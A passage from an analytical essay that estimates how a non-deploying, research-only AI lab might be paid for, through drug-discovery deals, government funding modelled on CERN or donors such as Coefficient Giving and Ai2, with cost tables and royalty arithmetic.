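| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The formula did no better than chance on Parkinson's patients, which suggests that it isn't detecting brain disease in general. But the intervals are very wide and overlap, so it's too early to be confident that fragment length beats the older signals. Goodfire also warns that length might correlate with something other than the disease, such as a quirk in how the data was collected. Larger tests are under way.

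This is an example of the microscope plan working in medicine. It also seems to have earned money, since Goodfire published *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* as a customer story on its website. Arrow's paradox didn't arise because Prima Mente engaged Goodfire before there was a secret to reveal. Prima Mente also already owned the model and wanted to know how to proceed with it.

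The work didn't need an expensive model either. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, and its first stage of training used 1.9 trillion tokens (small units of data). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so that stage took about 8 × 10^22 operations. If the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2 per hour each, it would cost about $180,000. The final run in the smallest reference budget costs $30 million, more than 150 times as much.

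### Proofs from models that run

Running a model often produces a more finished result than inspecting it does. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

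These are much more impressive discoveries than a handful of chess puzzles, but OpenAI can't charge anyone for using them. It gets prestige instead, which probably helps it hire people, raise money and sell its next model. Prestige could also help a study-only lab hire and raise money, but the lab would have no next model to sell. It also couldn't make discoveries this way without putting its model to work.

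### Isomorphic Labs sells designs and keeps its models

Isomorphic Labs is the best example of a company that sells discoveries instead of access. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the chess study, founded it inside Alphabet in 2021 to design drugs with AI. Its early work built on AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Drug companies tell Isomorphic what they want a drug to act on, and Isomorphic gives them molecules but not access to its latest system.

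Isomorphic Labs announced its first two deals in January 2024. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and could pay up to $1.7 billion more if the work reaches agreed milestones, plus a share of sales (Bloomberg, 2024). Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and some of the research costs, and could pay up to $1.2 billion more, according to Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024). Almost all of the money in such deals depends on success, though headlines usually give the total.

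| Deal | Upfront | Possible total, before royalties | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly and Isomorphic, 2024 | $45 million | about $1.7 billion | 3% |
| Novartis and Isomorphic, 2024 | $37.5 million | about $1.2 billion | 3% |
| AstraZeneca and CSPC | $110 million | $5.33 billion | 2% |
| All AI drug deals, first half of 2026 | $1.8 billion | over $50 billion | under 4% |

The AstraZeneca figures come from 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry. The totals for 2026 come from 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI失速、Anthropic破发，钱却疯狂涌入AI制药*.

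Paying this way solves much of Arrow's problem. Novartis doesn't have to judge what a molecule is worth before seeing it, because it pays most of the money only as the molecule passes each test. But the seller bears the risk and has to wait for the money. The two upfront payments total $82.5 million, which would fund a lab for about 100 days on the smallest reference budget and ten days on the middle one.

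Investors have provided most of Isomorphic's funding. It raised $600 million in 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, or $7.7 billion in all, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company wouldn't disclose its valuation, though 陈 cites a Bloomberg figure of about $50 billion. It has not yet tested a drug in people, and it has pushed back the target for its first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

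So investors will put billions into a lab that doesn't sell access to its models if they expect it to sell something else. That is better evidence for a study-only lab than Safe Superintelligence's fundraising, because Isomorphic's investors can get their money back from medicines alone. But Isomorphic sells the work of models that run constantly. Its 2026 funding announcement mentions AI agents that reason about biological systems as well as models that predict how molecules behave. A strict study-only lab could offer reasons a molecule might work, but drug companies mainly pay for the molecule.

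The arrangement also depends on a partner that does everything else. In a deal with Merck announced in November 2026, Isomorphic supplies molecular designs, while Merck provides the data and handles testing, manufacturing and sales of any resulting drug, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). 虎嗅网 expects large drug companies to gain the most from AI because they have laboratories, trial experience and decades of private data, including records of unpublished failures, and can buy AI from several suppliers.

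Some AI drug companies have struggled. Recursion has lost more than 90% of its 2021 peak share price, and BenevolentAI left the stock market in 2025. 陈 observes that the companies that failed tended to have algorithms but no laboratory to test their predictions, no trial results and no data of their own. A study-only lab would be in much the same position.

### When AI companies ask for a share

The big AI companies have noticed that their customers' discoveries could be worth more than subscriptions. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI would "share in the value created" through licensing, intellectual property agreements and pricing by results. The Information reported that at Davos she suggested OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovers with its technology. After her remarks caused some alarm,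 OpenAI's Kevin Weil clarified that this would apply to partnerships with large organisations and not to individual users' work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries following confusion*.

One version of the idea was to give biotech companies the software free in return for royalties. Albergotti (2026) noted in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* that AI can already generate many candidate drugs that probably won't be toxic. If promising candidates are that easy to get, a drug company has little reason to agree to pay a large share of its sales for one more.

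Anthropic has tried owning the drugs. In 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a company with fewer than ten employees, for $400 million in shares. In October it announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, which has one employee and is developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*, 2026). Owning the drug avoids Arrow's paradox because there is no secret to sell. But the owner has to pay for the trials, which Anthropic can do with money from its other business.

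Competition from these companies would make it harder for a study-only lab to sell discoveries. Ellis-Taitt (2026) argues in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that specialist AI firms have only a short time to show that they offer something the big labs can't build or buy.

### How many drugs would pay for the lab?

Suppose one drug candidate in ten succeeds, and each successful drug pays the lab $100 million a year in royalties, starting ten years after the discovery. To cover the middle budget of $3 billion a year, the lab would need royalties from 30 approved drugs at the same time, and so about 300 candidates.

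Royalties end when patents expire. If each drug pays royalties for ten years, the lab has to replace three of its 30 drugs every year. It therefore needs 30 new candidates a year, or about one every twelve days.

Only a very successful drug would earn $100 million a year in royalties. Under the Novartis deal, Isomorphic would receive a percentage of sales between the mid-single digits and the low double digits. To pay $100 million, a drug would have to sell $2 billion a year at a 5% royalty, or $1 billion at 10%. All 30 drugs together would have to sell between $30 billion and $60 billion a year. The upper figure is close to the total annual sales of Merck, one of the world's largest drug companies.

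Then there is the wait. The lab would spend $30 billion before its first royalty arrived, and whoever lent or invested that money would want a return on it. At 10% a year, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth $6.14 when they begin, so a candidate discovered today is worth:

*0.1 × $100 million × 6.14 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $24 million*

The lab would need about 127 such candidates every year to cover $3 billion. If its backers wanted a 25% annual return, each candidate would be worth less than $4 million, and the lab would need nearly 800 a year.

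| Yearly budget | Drugs paying at once | Candidates behind them | New candidates a year, ignoring the cost of waiting | New candidates a year, if money costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | 3 | 30 | 3 | 13 |
| $3 billion | 30 | 300 | 30 | 127 |
| $30 billion | 300 | 3,000 | 300 | 1,270 |

These assumptions are generous to the lab. One in ten is roughly the success rate for drugs already in human trials, and a finding extracted from a model would be at a much earlier stage. No regulator has yet approved a drug that AI discovered, so nobody knows whether such drugs will succeed more often.

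The lab could ask for more money upfront to avoid the wait. At the average of Isomorphic's first two deals, about $41 million, it would need 73 deals a year to cover the middle budget. AI drug deals worldwide brought in $1.8 billion upfront in the first half of 2026, or $3.6 billion a year at that pace, so the lab would need more than four-fifths of that money. Covering the smallest budget would take about seven deals a year. That's imaginable, but Isomorphic, which is led by a Nobel prizewinner, has announced only four partners in nearly three years.

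### Where discoveries sell best

Drugs are probably still the best field for selling discoveries. A patent on a molecule defines exactly what it covers, so a competitor can't easily copy the drug and claim to have made something different. One success can be worth billions, and drug companies are used to paying outsiders in stages.

The lab can also patent new materials and chemicals, and a buyer can often find out within months whether a battery material works, with no human trials. Payments would come sooner than for drugs, though a single material probably earns less than a successful drug.

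In finance, by contrast, researchers who found a price-predicting rule inside a model couldn't patent it and would lose most of its value by telling anyone. But they could trade on it themselves, which is the one case where Arrow's sole owner of a secret may do well. Trading would need no customers and might make money within weeks. However, the lab would need money to trade with and would have to keep its best findings secret. It would also be tempted to let the model do the trading.

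Diagnostic tests are less promising because of the limits on patenting natural links, and mathematics has almost nothing to sell.

The best fields for selling discoveries may not need a frontier model. Isomorphic and Prima Mente both built specialised models of biology, and Prima Mente's was cheap to train. A lab that wanted to support itself by selling discoveries would do better to inspect models like those, and would then have no commercial reason to spend $3 billion a year on a general one.

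## Could governments pay for it as they pay for particle accelerators?

Investors, parent companies and drug firms all want something in return for their money, and a study-only lab could offer them little. But governments sometimes spend billions on machines that produce only knowledge. The most famous of these are at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where physicists smash particles together to learn what matter is made of, then publish the results. Researchers and politicians have often proposed a "CERN for AI" that governments would fund in the same way.

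CERN shows that governments can pay on the right scale, but they mostly pay for AI today because they want people to use it. (The dollar figures below assume rough rates of $1.25 to the Swiss franc, $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound.)

### How countries pay for CERN

Under CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), member states pay towards both building and running costs. Every three years the council, made up of their delegates, sets each country's share by a two-thirds vote. The share depends on the country's average net national income over the latest three years, though the council can cap it or make allowances for poorer members. Each country has one vote however much it pays, and loses that vote if it falls about two years behind on its payments.

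CERN says its 25 member states are contributing 1.23 billion Swiss francs, or about $1.5 billion, in 2026. That is five times the smallest reference budget, half the middle one and a twentieth of the largest. The table shows what some member states pay, and what they would pay for a study-only lab that divided its costs the same way.

| Country | Share | Paid to CERN in 2026 | Lab costing $0.3 billion | Lab costing $3 billion | Lab costing $30 billion |
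|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | $315 million | $61 million | $613 million | $6.1 billion |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | $232 million | $45 million | $452 million | $4.5 billion |
| France | 13.0% | $200 million | $39 million | $389 million | $3.9 billion |
| Italy | 9.6% | $148 million | $29 million | $289 million | $2.9 billion |
| Estonia | 0.2% | $3 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | $50 million |

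Germany's contribution to CERN would cover the smallest budget by itself. Its share of the middle budget would come to about $7 a year per person, which rich countries could clearly afford. The largest budget is less clearly affordable, since it would cost each member nearly twenty times what it pays CERN.

The treaty also makes the money reliable. According to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding. That is long enough to train one model and study it for three years. A government acting alone can cancel a project more easily. The United States, for example, began building a larger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the country had spent about $2 billion and the expected cost had more than doubled.

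### How long big science takes

CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider, a ring of magnets 27 kilometres around, in December 1994. It cost about 6 billion Swiss francs, or $7.5 billion, including CERN's share of the detectors and computing. The first collisions came in November 2009, almost 15 years after approval. Physicists announced its most famous discovery, the Higgs boson, in July 2012.

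The next collider would take about as long. CERN's council will consider it around 2028, and CERN puts the cost at about 15 billion Swiss francs, most of which would come from the regular yearly budget. The collider would start running in the mid-2040s, according to Manila Bulletin's *Scientists release plans for an even bigger atom smasher*.

Some big projects finish early. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That is more than $6 billion in recent dollars, or about $0.5 billion a year.

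The James Webb Space Telescope, by contrast, ran over budget and launched late. In 2009 NASA set its budget at about $5 billion and planned a launch in 2014. It launched in December 2021 and cost nearly $10 billion.

The genome project is the more encouraging comparison for a study-only lab, because training one model on the middle budget and studying it for three years would cost $5.6 billion. The genome was also a fixed target, as one particular model would be, and reading DNA got cheaper as the project went on. A plan to stay at the frontier would have a moving target and would probably go more like the telescope.

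A frontier model delayed by seven years would be out of date when it was finished, whereas a delayed telescope can still observe the galaxies it was built to study.

### What would suit a government funder

A study-only lab resembles CERN in that no single country has to carry the cost and nobody expects the lab to pay for itself. CERN's members have funded it for over 70 years without owning shares in it or asking for a financial return.

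Governments have also accepted restrictions similar to the one a study-only lab would adopt. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Any amendment needs the agreement of every member state. A treaty could bar a lab from deploying its models in the same way, though investors would see that rule as a defect.

Open results would also spare the lab the problem of selling knowledge, and cheap copying would help that knowledge spread. If the lab discovered a sign of disease by studying a model, every hospital and drug company could use it. The value would go to the public, including the taxpayers who had paid for the lab.

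The genome project also shows that a public lab can survive a commercial rival. In 1998 a company called Celera set out to read the genome faster and sell access to its data. The public project sped up, and the two announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public version was free for anyone to use, which was a good reason to keep paying for it. A study-only lab could make a similar case for public funding, since companies keep most of what they know about their models secret.

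### Why AI chips aren't like a tunnel

AI is harder than physics to fund as big science, partly because its equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider in a tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine, and plans to run the collider until about 2041.

A collider that cost 6 billion francs and lasted about 30 years would cost 200 million francs a year, or $0.25 billion. Petropoulos and colleagues would spend about €25 billion on data centres. Spread over four years, that is €6.25 billion a year, or about $7.2 billion, nearly 30 times as much. The gap is smaller in practice, because buildings and power supplies outlast the chips. But a government that expected to pay only once would have to buy new chips every few years.

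A study-only lab could avoid this by renting its chips. The reference budgets already assume renting, so they include the chips' loss of value in the rent. The lab would then be a yearly expense rather than a large purchase. Politicians may like that less because renting gives them no new building to open.

Slow decisions would do more damage. CERN took almost four and a half years to get from a public proposal in December 1949 to full ratification, according to Seifert's informal history, *All sounds good except when you look*. If training costs grew 2.4 times a year over a similar period, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, a budget that would pay for a frontier run at the proposal would pay for about a fiftieth of one by ratification. Growth will probably slow eventually, but the budget would still be much too small.

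Petropoulos and colleagues reject the treaty route for this reason. They recommend a joint undertaking, a kind of EU body that can take both public and private money. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a joint undertaking and was running ten months after it was proposed. A joint undertaking would presumably be easier to alter than a treaty, so a lab set up as one would have a weaker guarantee that its promise would last.

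A study-only lab would also have commercial rivals, unlike CERN when it was looking for the Higgs boson, because several companies build and sell the kind of model it would study. A finance minister could reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund a worse model than the one the ministry already uses. The Human Genome Project had a commercial rival too, Celera, but the project could finish its work because the genome only had to be sequenced once, whereas AI companies will keep building new models.

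Finally, some results might be too dangerous to publish. A thorough map of a frontier model's knowledge could include how to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Findings about how the model works might also help others build stronger ones. Petropoulos and colleagues would split their institution into two security levels and have in-house teams do the sensitive work. A study-only lab could do the same, but the more it kept secret, the less it could show the public. Its funders would also own a powerful model that nobody was using, and their defence ministries might take an interest in it.

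### What governments spend on AI now

Governments already fund AI research, but mostly with well below what a frontier lab needs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models for dangers, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. That is less than a third of the smallest reference budget. In the United States, a federal task force proposed in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing and data for academics. The pilot that began in 2024 was far smaller and relied partly on computing that companies donated.

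The EU's virtual institute for AI in science, RAISE, will receive €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. A project that 19 EU countries launched in September 2026 should put more than €10 billion into European industrial AI, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. That is nearly a hundred times RAISE's funding.

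Much of the new money is for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres. In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding to build up to seven of them, for about €30 billion in all. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, governments and the EU would put in about €10 billion and private investors the other €20 billion, but only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened.

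The table shows how long each sum would last if a study-only lab received all of it, which of course it wouldn't.

| Public programme | Amount | On the smallest budget | On the middle budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, one year | £66 million | 3.5 months | 11 days |
| RAISE, total | €107 million | 5 months | 15 days |
| US research resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion | nearly 9 years | 10 months |
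| Gigafactories, public part | €10 billion | 38 years | nearly 4 years |

The public part of the gigafactory money would cover the largest budget for less than five months.

A study-only lab would be more likely to get computing time than cash. Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, so seven would have at least 700,000. If governments control a third of those, in line with their share of the money, they would have about 233,000. The smallest budget pays for about 11,400 chips running around the clock, or 5% of the governments' share, which seems possible for a well-connected research project. The middle budget pays for 114,000, or half of the governments' share, which they would be very unlikely to give to one lab that had promised not to produce anything for industry. The largest would need more chips than all seven sites would have.

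The lab would also have to compete with users the funders prefer. The European Commission says the gigafactories have a focus on "complex industrial and mission-critical applications", and their private investors will want paying customers. Many research teams also share the existing public supercomputers. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, has about 5,400 AI chips. If the British government gave all of them to a study-only lab, the lab would have about half the computing in the smallest budget.

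### Europe's new non-profit lab

The nearest thing to a publicly backed study-only lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing with private investment to create a research lab. The lab will be a non-profit, and its private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

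The computing may be worth more than the cash. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million chip-hours a year, but AI agents write that site's articles and no person checks them before publication, so the figure needs confirming. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $200 million a year, the same amount the smallest reference budget spends on compute. The private money comes to about $184 million a year, more than the $100 million that budget needs for staff and overhead. So EFAI may have somewhat more than $0.3 billion a year.

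A more cautious estimate uses the total initial funding, which Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports as over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. If that sum includes computing and has to last five years, EFAI has about $230 million a year, roughly three-quarters of the smallest reference budget. On either estimate, governments and companies have agreed to fund a non-profit AI lab at about the size of that budget. This is the best evidence that public money could pay for a study-only lab of that size.

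But EFAI won't only study models. Its researchers will also look for new designs for AI systems, such as models of the physical world. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that early plans included agents and companies spun out of the lab's work. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, praised the plan for protecting researchers from commercial pressure to "release or perish" and approved of the intention to hand over successful ventures once private investors could take them on.

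European governments want the lab partly so they can rely less on American and Chinese AI, and a model nobody uses wouldn't help with that. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition that will pay for one project to train a frontier model, has the same aim (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A study-only lab that applied would be promising not to provide the usable model that the money is meant to pay for.

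Governments also founded CERN partly for political reasons. Seifert argues that American officials backed it partly to keep European physicists busy with science that wouldn't lead quickly to bombs. The details are disputable, and Seifert jokingly rates the essay as close to propaganda. But a government might one day fund a study-only lab for a similar reason, to give talented AI researchers important work that didn't speed up the AI race.

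### The proposals for a CERN for AI

People have used "CERN for AI" to describe quite different institutions. The scientist Gary Marcus, an early advocate, wanted a large international collaboration that shared its results globally, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). Later proposals differ most in what the institution would do with its models.

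In the most detailed blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* from the Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is about $11.5 billion to $13.4 billion a year, roughly four times the middle reference budget and 40% of the largest. The money would come mainly from the EU, member countries and companies, with some from licensing and renting out spare computing capacity.

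The institution's research goals include interpretability, but it would also release or use its models. At first it would publish their weights for anyone to download. If a model became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to approved firms. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell the models' answers through its own product team. A study-only lab would use a dangerous model only for research.

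Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a larger merger. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that countries and companies gradually combine their efforts into one civilian project. The project would first build secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make the technology safe, then take AI well beyond human ability and distribute smaller versions around the world. It would therefore also use its models, not only study them.

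But Brundage's proposal would create one of the conditions that Hubinger thought microscopes needed, a project far enough ahead of everyone else to go slowly. Such a project could spend a year examining a model before deciding what to do with it. Brundage admits that the idea lacks a detailed plan that would fit the interests of companies and governments. Those interests are the main obstacle, since the leaders would have to give up their lead.

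*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a less complete merger, in which the United States and its allies would share the cost of frontier infrastructure with companies. The paper points out that companies have built oil fields and gas terminals for $20 billion to $50 billion, so projects of this size are normal. But an oil field is paid for once and produces oil for decades, while the largest reference budget would require that much money every year and earn nothing.

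The proposal closest to a study-only lab is the AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would have leading researchers and a lot of computing power, and would get its models by agreement from the companies that build them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar "CERN for AI Safety", meant to help people understand and control AI systems. The Safety Project wouldn't sell its models, but its purpose would be to help others deploy AI reliably. Because it wouldn't pay for training, it might fit a budget between the smallest and the middle one.

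### The objections

Chatham House, a London think tank, gives arguments for and against a public institution. The advantages it sees include independence from profit and research that companies have little reason to do. It also thinks a computing centre could grow much faster than an accelerator, because its owners can add chips in batches.

Most of the doubts it raises are about other problems. Big scientific collaborations often run late and over budget. An institution that didn't build the most capable models would depend on companies to share theirs, and might find out about problems late. Researchers might prefer to stay where the best models are, and public-sector salaries could also put them off. Companies that handed over copies of their models would worry about theft and losing their commercial secrets.

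An international AI lab would face harder politics than CERN did when it was founded in 1954. *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration* (Schukraft, 2004) describes how CERN kept scientists from East and West working together through the Cold War. But particle physics had little military or commercial value by then. AI has a lot of both, and most of the leading labs are in the United States and China, which see each other as rivals. A lab that included both countries would be hard to set up, and if it left one out, that country would see it as part of the AI race.

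Some European scientists instead complain that governments use CERN's name without copying what made it work. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that CERN succeeds because it brings people, money and equipment together in one place, and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of this. RAISE, for example, is a network of existing institutions. Spreading the money around is a common way to get many countries to agree, but a lab training one large model needs most of its chips in one place.

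Chatham House concedes that interpretability research may not need access to the latest models, so a public institution could do it without training frontier models or asking companies for theirs. That would bring the cost down to what governments already pay for other science, but the institution would be studying weaker models than the ones people are worried about.

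## Could donors pay for it?

Donations should suit a lab that earns nothing, because donors ask for nothing back. When OpenAI depended on donations, it received about $240 million in cash and computing, well short of what its founders wanted. Donors to AI safety have far more money now, and the largest of them could fund a small study-only lab alone. But a lab near the frontier would cost about three times what that donor gives to all of AI safety, and the money most likely to fill the gap is in shares of companies that sell AI models.

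### What donors give now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the biggest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training people for the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, which is more than the smallest reference budget for a whole year.

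Some of these commitments cover several years, so researchers receive less than this in any one year. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. That grant would run the smallest reference lab for about six months.

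A total of $1 billion is three times the smallest budget, a third of the middle one and a thirtieth of the largest. The total doubled one year and nearly tripled the next, about as fast as the leading labs' spending has grown. If it tripled in 2027, it would cover the middle budget, but only if Coefficient Giving stopped funding everyone else.

The main difficulty with the middle budget is that a donor would have to think studying one company-sized model was worth more than funding about 85 organisations the size of Redwood. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year, and the middle budget is $3 billion a year.

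However, if donors end up with more money than good researchers to give it to, a study-only lab could use a lot of it. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. On the middle budget, the lab would spend two-thirds of its money on computing and could manage with 350 to 700 people.

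### The Allen Institute for AI

Donors already pay one American non-profit to train language models. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014, and most of its money has come from his estate. Its expenses rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. The 2024 figure is about half the smallest reference budget. Contributions made up 99% of Ai2's revenue that year.

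Ai2 is best known for its Olmo models. It publishes the parameters along with the training data and code, so that other researchers can see exactly how it made them. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the cost of one, which has 32 billion parameters. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 chips:

*56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 ≈ $2.75 million*

Ai2 later trained the model for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about $0.2 million at the same price. The final run in the smallest reference budget would cost $30 million, roughly ten times Ai2's $3 million. As at the big labs, the final run is a small part of Ai2's costs, about 2% of what the institute spent in 2024.

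Ai2 has other supporters too. The US National Science Foundation is putting $75 million into a five-year project to build open models for science, and Nvidia is adding $77 million in money and equipment, according to Jon Peddie Research. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a public tool for projecting climate change, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). All of these funders are paying for something that other people will use. Ai2's openness helps it raise this money, and a lab that didn't release its models would lack that advantage.

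In March 2026 the nonprofit Ai2 lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and some of its top researchers to Microsoft. Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to weigh whether donations were best spent on trying to keep pace.

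Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the Olmo work, also left. In his parting post on Interconnects, *Farewell Ai2*, he describes the models as influential though far from the frontier, even for their size. He thinks fully open methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind as they have ever been, and still losing ground.

Ai2 still trains models. The project's new computing cluster is running, and in October the institute released code for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each word. But it is also putting more effort into agents and tools for scientists. At the end of November it released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 built them so that researchers can follow how abilities develop during training, and saved copies of each model along the way.

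Donors paid for the Olmicro models, whose main purpose is study, though Ai2 gives them away and they are tiny by current standards. Ai2's history suggests that donors will support an AI lab for more than a decade and let its spending grow, in Ai2's case to about half the smallest budget by 2024. It also suggests that the people in charge of the money start to doubt the value of that spending when the aim is to match the leading labs.

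### LawZero

LawZero's motives are closer to those of a study-only lab. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, launched it in Montreal in June 2025. It is building a system Bengio calls Scientist AI, which explains what it observes and estimates how likely a claim is to be true, but doesn't take actions. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the system will have neither memory nor goals.

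However, LawZero intends people to run the finished system. Scientist AI would check what AI agents are about to do and flag risky actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. LawZero (2025) also expects it to generate trustworthy hypotheses for scientists. This makes it more like an oracle than a microscope, because people would rely on its answers.

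LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant took the total above $35 million that August, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", but gave no figure. Nvidia donated computing power in July, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and test core parts of Scientist AI.

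We can roughly estimate how big LawZero's models can be from its funding. If it spent half of its $35 million renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 1,000 of them for a year. Ai2 used about that many for Olmo 3, and a year would be long enough to repeat that training run six times. The whole $35 million would cover six weeks of the smallest reference budget and four days of the middle one.

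Nvidia's donation and Canada's promise could change this a lot. But Bengio is one of the most famous researchers in the field and has made avoiding dangerous AI his life's work. His lab raised only $35 million from donors in its first few months, so an unknown founder would probably raise less.

### Paying for the lab forever

A donor could also give the lab an endowment, a fund that it invests and never uses up. Such funds commonly pay out about 5% a year, which a good mix of investments can usually support without shrinking after inflation. The size of the endowment is then:

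*endowment = yearly budget ÷ payout rate*

| Yearly budget | Endowment at 5% | Endowment at 4% | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $6 billion | $7.5 billion | six years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments at the 2026 rate |
| $3 billion | $60 billion | $75 billion | Harvard's endowment, about $57 billion in 2025 |
| $30 billion | $600 billion | $750 billion | a third of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading |

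An endowment would protect the lab better than any other source of money, because no investor could pull out and no government could cancel the funding. The lab could also refuse to sell its models without worrying about how to pay salaries the next year.

But an endowment pays roughly the same amount each year, so the lab would fall behind the leaders like any other lab on a fixed budget. It would do better to spend the fund itself. If it tripled its spending each year, a lab with $60 billion could spend $3 billion, $9 billion and $27 billion in the first three years and have $21 billion left, but the fourth year would cost $81 billion.

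The smallest endowment looks odd for the same reason. A donor could fund a lab well behind the frontier forever for $6 billion, or pay for one model on the middle budget and three years of studying it for $5.6 billion, then close the lab. The second option seems much better if the worry is about the next few years. Donors who expect powerful AI soon would presumably agree with that, and Coefficient Giving says it now expects powerful AI sooner than it used to.

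### The OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion

Owners of stakes in AI companies could afford sums like these. When OpenAI changed its legal structure in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it, received a stake that OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Spending five per cent of that each year would provide $6.5 billion, more than twice the middle budget.

The Foundation has spent very little of this so far. The table goes from what it owns to what it has given away.

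| | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in OpenAI, October 2025 | $130 billion | shares, at a price agreed that month |
| Commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | a promise with no end date |
| Spending planned for the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion | a plan, covering four programmes |
| Health data grants, September 2026 | over $125 million | an initial set of grants |
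| Community grants, in two waves from December 2025 | $50 million | awards to local non-profits |
| All grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | money paid out |

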